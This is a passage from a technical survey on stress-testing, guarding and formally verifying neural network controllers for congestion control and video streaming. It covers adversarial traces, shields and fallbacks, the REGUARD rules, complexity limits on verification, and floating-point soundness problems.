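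In one set of tests, the adversary falsified the minimum round-trip time that the controller received. With errors of up to 5%, utilisation fell by less than one percentage point for Orca, Canopy and Vegas, and by 4.5 points for BBR. With errors of up to 50%, it fell by 2.6 points for Canopy, 7.7 for Orca, 10.6 for Vegas and 14.7 for BBR.

In the other set, the adversary controls the link's bandwidth, between 1 and 96 megabits per second. The average change per step may not exceed 48 megabits per second, which still allows abrupt swings. Chen and colleagues kept the most damaging trace for each of six controllers and ran all six on each of those traces. The table compares the lowest utilisation with the average on random traces under the same limits.

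| Controller | Utilisation, random traces | Lowest utilisation, attack traces | Longest average queueing delay, attack traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6% | 83.5% | 72 ms |
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 79 ms |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 51 ms |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 55 ms |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 26 ms |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 41 ms |

Orca and Canopy lost the least utilisation, and their worst results were better than those of the hand-written algorithms. Illinois, which responds to both loss and delay, came close. LP is a weak comparison because its designers built it to give way to other traffic. The paper attributes the learned controllers' advantage to faster reactions, since their windows changed far more sharply than the others' and followed the bandwidth more closely.

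These results support the paper's conclusion that learned controllers are more robust, but only for utilisation. Canopy had the longest average queueing delay of the six controllers on every attack trace and on the random traces. An adversary rewarded for increasing delay might have produced a different ranking.

Canopy's long delays also seem to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that its 95th-percentile delay was lower than Orca's. In the clean runs of the round-trip tests, Canopy's was 45.5 milliseconds and Orca's was 12.5. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues used the Canopy controller trained for robustness to noise, while the low delays came from the one trained for the performance property. Chen and colleagues don't say which one they tested.

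Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Orca's clean utilisation was 81.4% on 14 of the 18 simulated traces but 94.1% in a later experiment that appears to use the same set. Even if the other four traces had reached 100%, the average over all 18 would be only 85.5%.

### When a search finds nothing

A scenario with high regret is a counterexample that anyone can replay, and it proves that the worst case is at least this bad. A search that finds only small losses proves much less. Hè and colleagues derive a bound on what their search can miss. Suppose the scenario it returns, ẽ, is within ε of the highest regret measured against the available references, and that in the true worst case e* the best available reference falls short of the ideal one by at most δ. Then

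R(ẽ) ≥ R(e*) − ε − δ.

If the search returns a regret of 4%, the true worst case is therefore at most 4% + ε + δ. However, this bound gives no numerical limit on the worst case, because nobody has measured ε for this search and the paper does not claim that a particular learning algorithm achieves any given value of it.

The attacks on Cubic show how much a search can miss. The adversary trained against Cubic reduced its utilisation to 86.8%, but a trace from the adversary trained against Vegas reduced it to 75.7%. That trace also met the condition on delay, so the search against Cubic could have found it. For Orca, the most damaging trace came from the adversary trained against Illinois.

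The 3/n bound for random tests doesn't apply either, because the adversary doesn't draw its scenarios at random from the conditions of real use. A search that finds no failures is still useful evidence if the same method found serious failures in similar controllers. That evidence covers only the scenarios the constraints allow and the kind of loss the reward measures.

### Shields, safety filters and fallbacks

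A guard can enforce a property without any proof about the neural network. The three common designs differ in how they handle a disallowed action. Suppose an engineer has shown that queueing delay stays within its limit as long as the window is at most 50 packets, and the policy outputs a window of 80.

A shield has a set of permitted actions for each state, and replaces any other action with one from the set. It might be set up to use a cautious default of 25 packets. A safety filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

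minimize |a − π(s)| over all actions a permitted in state s.

In the example, the filter sets the window to 50. A barrier function often determines the permitted actions, so that each one keeps the next state inside the safe set. Bilal and colleagues' certified operator is a safety filter for routers.

In a fallback arrangement, which control engineers call a Simplex architecture, a trusted controller takes over when a monitor detects a problem and later returns control to the learned policy. The trusted controller must itself satisfy the property, which long use does not guarantee. Cubic has run on the Internet for years, but it keeps enlarging its window until packets are lost, so falling back to Cubic would not keep the window below 50 packets. The rule for switching back also matters, because repeated switching between two controllers can make the loop unstable even if each is stable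 on its own.

All three designs have to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Suppose a queue may hold at most 100 packets, the link removes 10 per interval, and new packets take one interval to arrive. If the queue holds 95 packets and 20 more are in flight, it will hold 105 in the next interval whatever the sender does now. The guard should have blocked the previous decision, so its model has to include packets in flight. A permitted action is safe in the long run only if every state it can lead to also has a permitted action.

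If these conditions hold, the guarantee, unlike a verifier's certificate, remains valid when the neural network is retrained or replaced. But it depends on the accuracy of the guard's model and measurements, and an Internet sender cannot directly observe the path's queue or capacity.

### REGUARD's rules

REGUARD includes a guard that corrects actions without a model of the path. It learns when to intervene from the scenarios found by the search:

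1. It compares the policy with the best reference in each high-regret scenario, recording states, actions and rewards.
2. It labels each state "back off" if the policy acted too aggressively compared with the reference, or "push harder" if it acted too cautiously. If the regret is small or the direction unclear, the label is "abstain".
3. It runs the policy on ordinary traces to find the usual range of each input. A rule learner then looks for combinations of thresholds that predict the labels.
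4. While the policy runs, the guard compares the current inputs with the rules. If no rule matches, the action goes through unchanged.
5. It searches for new failures of the guarded policy, adds them to the data and learns a complete new set of rules.

For Sage, the correction raises or lowers the action by a fixed step, within the permitted range. For Pensieve, the rules set a minimum and maximum bitrate. If the policy chooses a bitrate outside these limits, the guard replaces it with the one inside them that the policy rates highest. Park's guard uses one set of rules to detect risky states and another to list acceptable servers, and it picks the listed server that the policy rates highest.

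One of Pensieve's rules requires a bitrate below 750 kilobits per second when the playback buffer is almost empty, a recent throughput reading is unusually low, a recent download took unusually long, and the next segment is large. An engineer can read such a rule and judge whether it makes sense, which is not possible with a network's weights.

The table shows the average gap to the reference after each round. REGUARD ran a new search against the guarded policy each time, so the scenarios differ between rounds. Pensieve's values are on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a factor of ten.

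| Policy | Ordinary traces, no guard | Worst cases, no guard | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| Park | 0.3% | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

(Park's gap without a guard was 43.5% in the main comparison. Hè and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

After the first round, the guard reduced the gap on ordinary traces by 33% for Sage, 19% for Pensieve and 36% for Park. It also helped in scenarios generated by other search methods, but the benefit varied widely. It removed 99% of Sage's gap in one set of these scenarios but only 22% of Pensieve's in another.

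The guard adds a modest amount of computation. On average, Sage used 41% of its 10-millisecond interval to make a decision without the guard and 48–50% with it. Pensieve's share rose from 4% to 11–32%, depending on the round. Because these are averages, an occasional decision could still be late.

Retraining on difficult scenarios is an alternative to a guard, but it can worsen ordinary performance. In tests by Hè and colleagues, it made Sage's gap on ordinary traces up to about 15 times as large. Chen and colleagues had more success with Orca when one training trace in five came from the adversary. Utilisation rose from 85.5% to 91.7% on the attack trace and barely changed on ordinary simulated traces, although queueing delay on the ordinary traces rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. When four in five training traces came from the adversary, utilisation on random traces fell to 34%. A guard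 avoids this problem by leaving the policy unchanged wherever no rule applies.

But REGUARD's rules are learned from examples, so they don't guarantee any property. One of Sage's rules makes it send more aggressively when loss is unusually high, the round trip is short and the delivery rate is low. This response is right when a radio link drops packets at random, but on a link with a tiny buffer, the same readings can mean the sender is causing the losses. The rule sets no upper limit on loss, so it can also apply when half the packets are lost. In that case, whiRL's third requirement for Aurora is a lower rate. An engineer could put a shield after the learned rules to enforce that requirement.

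### Canopy's certificate at run time

Canopy does not appear to use its certificate to trigger a fallback. In the first version of the method, Yang and colleagues use the certificates from their test runs only to measure how often the policy satisfies the property. The abstract of the revised paper, *Canopy*, describes certification for training and evaluation but mentions no fallback.

A guard could enforce the performance property at every step, for any neural network, without a verifier. If all recent delays were in the top quarter of the range, it would set the window to the smaller of the proposed window and the previous one. If they were all in the bottom quarter, it would use the larger of the two. This takes one comparison of windows per decision. In the run where Orca kept cutting its window despite an almost empty queue, such a guard would have blocked each cut that followed a series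 of low delays.

Training with the verifier's score is still useful, because a policy that rarely proposes a forbidden change can choose its other actions accordingly. If the guard intervenes often, the window may stay at an unsuitable size because the policy keeps proposing changes in the wrong direction. Neither the property nor the guard limits queueing delay.

The robustness property is harder to enforce because it concerns what the policy would have done with slightly different readings, so checking one proposed action is not enough. The sender would have to run the verifier at each step and use a fallback whenever the check failed.

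### The price of overriding

A common objection to guards is that frequent overrides discard the benefit of learning. If a hand-written controller makes most of the decisions, there is little reason to deploy a neural network.

Hè and colleagues do not report how often their rules changed an action, so their results can't directly test the objection. Performance improved on ordinary traces, which shows that the overrides did not do more harm than good there. The effect of overrides also depends on their size and timing, so many small corrections might matter less than a few made at the wrong moments.

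Canopy's test runs give a rough estimate of how often a fallback based on the robustness certificate would take over. If it acted at every step the verifier did not fully certify, it would have replaced the Canopy controller trained for robustness at 30–56% of steps and Orca at more than 95%. The actual rates would differ, since each override changes the states that follow. Many of the overrides would also be unnecessary, because the verifier's loose bounds can reject an action that satisfies the property.

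An engineer can reduce unnecessary overrides by using tighter bounds, or by training the policy with the guard in place so that it learns to stay within the limits. Without such training, the guard's corrections can lead to states that did not occur in the simulator during training.

A worst-case guarantee makes some overrides unavoidable. A guard that keeps the window small enough for the lowest capacity the link might have must override almost every good decision while the link is fast, however well the policy has learned. REGUARD avoids these overrides by intervening only in states that resemble past failures, so it cannot guarantee anything about failures its search has not found.

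## Why many properties of neural controllers cannot be certified in practice

Four limits explain why engineers have few proofs about neural controllers and fall back on searches and guards. A verifier may need too much computation, or its bounds may be too loose to settle the question. The network it checks may differ from the one that runs. A proof about the running system also depends on assumptions about the environment, which may be false. Better tools can reduce the computation needed and tighten the bounds, and careful engineering can remove most differences between the verified and deployed policies, but no verifier can provide missing information about the environment, such as the properties of an Internet path.

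### Logic puzzles inside a neural network

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could verify every ReLU network quickly could therefore be used to solve a large family of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Solving it means determining whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. With 50 variables there are 2^50 choices, about a quadrillion.

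The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, so "not x" is 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three terms are 0, the clause fails, the ReLU outputs 1, and y is 0. If at least one term is 1, the clause holds, the ReLU outputs 0, and y is 1. The final output is the sum of y over all n clauses, so it reaches n only if every clause holds. A verifier that proves the output always stays below n also proves that the puzzle has no solution, and any counterexample is a solution.

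The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which the property has to exclude. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the output ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is small, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. The printed condition doesn't exclude these values, because x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring the output to equal ε works, because only x = 0 and x = 1 produce that value. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out flaws in this and another part of the proof and repair both, so the theorem stands.

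They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, like whiRL's version of Aurora. It becomes easier only if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Once a verifier has chosen a mode for every ReLU, the remaining problem is a linear program, which it can solve quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case and doesn't predict how long a particular network will take to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have up to 2^300 combinations of ReLU modes, yet three tools solved every competition problem about them. Over the inputs that a typical precondition allows, many ReLUs stay in one mode, which leaves far fewer combinations to check.

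Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, note that the theorem of Katz and colleagues is about finding counterexamples, not proving that none exist. A counterexample is a short list of inputs that anyone can check. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some true properties have no short proof, so a verifier that had to prove every safe verdict would sometimes have to output a very long proof.

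A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs, but the number of boxes then grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting each of the nine inputs in diffRL's version of Aurora into ten pieces makes a billion boxes. At 50,000 boxes per batch, α,β-CROWN would need 20,000 batches, which is feasible. For the 30 inputs in whiRL's version, the same grid has 10^30 boxes. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer boxes, but it isn't guaranteed to.

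### Endless runs

Given enough time, a verifier can prove or disprove any claim about a fixed number of decisions if the model of the path is also piecewise linear, because the copies of the policy and the path model, one for each decision, then form a single larger network. No program can do this for every claim about endless runs, because a small ReLU network can simulate a computer when its outputs are fed back as inputs.

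In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky showed that a program with two counters can carry out any computation by only adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1, and testing whether it is zero. A neural control loop can store a counter with value n as the number x = 2^(−n), which stays between 0 and 1. Halving x adds 1 to the counter, and doubling x subtracts 1. The expression ReLU(2x − 1) equals 1 if the counter is zero and 0 otherwise. Further ReLUs keep track of the current line of the program. A verifier that could always decide whether such a loop ever reaches a given state could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

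This doesn't rule out proofs for individual controllers. Unrolling the loop step by step eventually finds any violation of a safety property, so the hard cases are true properties for which nobody can find an invariant set or a Lyapunov function. Real computers store numbers with finite precision, so the policy has finitely many possible inputs. If the path model is finite too, a program could in principle check every state. But nine 32-bit inputs already have 2^288 combinations, or about 5 × 10^86.

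### What interval bounds can never prove

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that interval bounds cannot certify some requirements for any network, however it is trained. In the paper's example, the network has one input x. Its output must be negative when x is within a distance r of −2 or 2, and positive when x is within r of 0, for every r below 1.

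The network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

meets this requirement, because it equals 1 − |x|. For inputs between −r and r, its lowest output is 1 − r, which is positive. Interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs reach r on the same input, so its lower bound is 1 − 2r. The proof therefore fails once r reaches 0.5.

Other networks may do better than this one, but none can succeed for every r. The output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it must be 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, the bounds from interval arithmetic include that output on some interval strictly between those inputs. Here the bounds include 0 on some interval inside (−1, 1), so they cannot show that the output is positive there.

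Networks with a single hidden layer have a further limit. Suppose neighboring points lie 2 apart, the required signs alternate from one point to the next, and the network must tolerate input errors of up to α. Interval arithmetic then cannot certify any such network for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

These theorems are a problem only when the output has to rise and then fall. Canopy's performance property does not require this, since the window must not shrink at low delay and must not grow at high delay. Interval bounds are exact if a network has no negative weights, as in the monotone designs described earlier, because the output is highest when every input is at its upper bound.

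The theorems also do not cover tighter methods. If the verifier splits the range at 0, interval arithmetic gives the exact bounds for f on both pieces. Linear bounds prove the requirement without splitting, because their lower bound for f is exactly 1 − r. They can fail on other networks, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that even methods that bound several neurons jointly are incomplete, however much computation they use. Splitting the input region, or rewriting the network in an equivalent form, makes them complete. A verifier can therefore overcome a lack of precision with more computation, but this brings back the exponential growth described above.

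*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a positive result about interval bounds. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ above 0, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that its interval bounds on every box are within δ of the function's true range. Wang and colleagues extended this result to most other activation functions. In the three-point example, a suitable network therefore exists for r = 0.9, though no single network works for every r up to 1.

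The proof includes a method for building the network, but the network's size can grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues show that, under the same standard assumption, no efficient method exists, even when starting with a network that already has the property.

### When tighter bounds train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training on a verifier's tighter bounds gave worse results than training on looser ones, contrary to what an engineer would expect. They trained the same classifier of handwritten digits with several kinds of bounds and measured the share of test images whose predictions they could then certify. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, later made a similar comparison and tested a remedy. The table shows the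 share certified in both studies.

| Bounds used in training | 2021 | 2024, ordinary training | 2024, smoothed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 86.8% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| Intervals for inner layers, linear bounds for the output | 75.4% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Linear bounds throughout | 70.2% | 90.0% | 91.9% |

Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter bounds create a harder optimization problem. They prove that if one method's bounds are always tighter than another's, a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with the tighter ones. But real training follows gradients, and linear bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly.

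Balauca and colleagues illustrate such a jump with the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and the interval bound is also 1. CROWN's usual rule instead gives a lower bound of w when w is positive and 1 otherwise. As w decreases to 0, this bound falls towards 0, then jumps to 1. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect the jump.

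Averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights turns the jump into a slope. With this smoothing, the tightest bounds gave the best result, but it was only 0.7 percentage points better than ordinary interval training. The method also needs careful tuning, because too much smoothing flattens the differences that training is meant to follow.

Both studies trained classifiers with gradient-based methods, so it is unclear how far the paradox applies to Canopy. Canopy's learning algorithm doesn't differentiate the interval bounds, so jumps may do less harm. Balauca and colleagues tested two smoothing methods, and both worked best with the tightest bounds. One of these methods comes from reinforcement learning and, like Canopy's algorithm, needs no gradient of the bounds. Tighter bounds might therefore improve Canopy, though training would be slower.

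### The verified network and the deployed one

A proof applies only to the network that was checked, however precise the verifier is. whiRL and diffRL checked versions of Aurora retrained with ReLUs, while the original uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. A proof about either version does not carry over to the original, even if they all earn the same reward, because they may have learned different rules.

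An engineer can remove this difference by deploying the ReLU version, or avoid it by using a better tool. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can compute linear bounds for smooth functions as well as ReLUs.

Another possible difference is that diffRL checks only the mean of Aurora's random actions. Zangooei and colleagues defend this on the grounds that deployed networking policies mostly take the most probable action, which for a normal distribution is the mean, so the proof covers the actual decision. But if an operator leaves sampling on, the policy can often violate a property proved for its mean. Suppose a verifier proves that under heavy loss the mean is always at most −0.25, so the policy should lower its rate. With diffRL's standard deviation of 0.5, a policy with a mean of exactly −0.25 would still raise its rate in 31% of decisions.

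### Rounding errors

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether rounding in the deployed network matters in practice, using image classifiers and a certifier that itself computes without rounding. The certifier certifies an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the image and L is an upper bound on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes.

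For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only when ε, the size of the change, was at most about two millionths. His search found none at the usual values of ε, between 0.14 and 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared for ε up to 0.009, so they are a greater concern on low-precision hardware.

Murray then deliberately altered the weights of the digit classifier, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. With exact numbers the two changes almost cancel, but near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so smaller differences are lost to rounding. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the network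 classified differently. After a similar change to a classifier of colour photographs, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

Murray's solution is to require a larger lead:

lead > L × ε + (a bound on the rounding error).

The check takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. It covers ReLU networks but not tanh networks, because computing tanh introduces its own rounding errors. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier that has no such proof.

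The order of operations matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity hid sums of this kind in an image classifier and used the result to switch its predictions. With one software library on a graphics processor, one of the resulting networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the hidden switches.

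Both attacks require control over the weights, so they matter most for an operator who installs a policy from someone else. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rules, and computing the bounds with exactly the same settings. Interval bounds then cover every output of the deployed network. Fixing these details is easier for a small controller on a single processor core than for a large model on a graphics processor.

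Rounding can also invalidate a proof whose safety margin is very small. The certificates of Mandal and colleagues require V to fall by at least 0.0000001 per decision. Rounding in the policy slightly changes the action and therefore the next state. If this change raises V at the next state by more than that margin, the proof no longer guarantees that V falls, although in most states V may fall by much more than the minimum.

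A more thorough approach is to verify the program code itself, including its arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that don't exist. PeSCo certified 10 false properties. Better tools could reduce these failures, but for now code-level verification solves far fewer problems than verification of the idealized network.

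### An environment that nobody can bound

A proof about the running system covers only the environment in its model. The certificates of Mandal and colleagues, for example, assume a model with exactly one next state for each state and action, so they don't cover a spacecraft whose thrusters are slightly weaker than modeled. An engineer can measure a thruster and add a margin, but it is much harder to bound the behavior of an Internet path.

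Competing senders react to the same queue, so their traffic isn't like random noise. Suppose a link carries 1 packet per millisecond and its buffer holds 200 packets. A learned policy keeps its own window small, but a Cubic sender on the same link keeps growing its window until the buffer overflows. Packets then wait up to 200 milliseconds, whatever the learned policy does. If the model allows such a competitor, no controller can guarantee a queueing delay of at most 50 milliseconds.

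Sudden changes in capacity set a similar limit even for a single sender. Suppose the minimum round trip is 50 milliseconds and the capacity can fall from 1 to 0.1 packets per millisecond at any moment. The sender cannot detect the fall for 50 milliseconds, because it relies on returning acknowledgements. If it was using 90% of the link, it sends another 45 packets before it can react, while the link transmits only 5. The remaining 40 take 400 milliseconds to drain. To keep the delay below 100 milliseconds, the queue must not exceed 10 packets, so the sender can send at most 15 in those 50 milliseconds. It can therefore never use more than 30% of the faster link.

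Hidden state makes the proof harder. An invariant set may be defined by the true queue and capacity, but the policy's action can depend only on its measurements. The same measurements may fit many combinations of queue, capacity and competing traffic, and the proof has to show that the policy's action is acceptable for all of them.

The usual solution is to use a deliberately permissive model, such as Arun's adversary. Adding behaviours to a model can only make a property harder to prove, so a proof holds for the real path as long as the model allows everything that path can do.

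A permissive model also makes some requirements impossible to prove for any controller. If the adversary can hold every packet for 50 milliseconds, no controller can guarantee that packets arrive less than 50 milliseconds late. In whiRL's even more permissive model, one can prove that Aurora reacts to high latency, but not that latency then falls.

An engineer can respond by restricting the model or by weakening the requirement. Limiting how fast the capacity may fall makes stronger guarantees possible, but only for links whose capacity falls no faster than the limit. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the permissive model and apply the requirement only from two seconds after a change in capacity, accepting that the change itself may cause a long queue.

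A verifier's counterexample doesn't show whether a better policy would have avoided it. Retraining can't help if the requirement is impossible to meet, as with the 100-millisecond limit above for a sender that must also use 90% of the link. Before training a policy for a new requirement, an engineer can use a similar calculation to check whether even a controller that knows the model perfectly, but not the current state of the path, could meet it.
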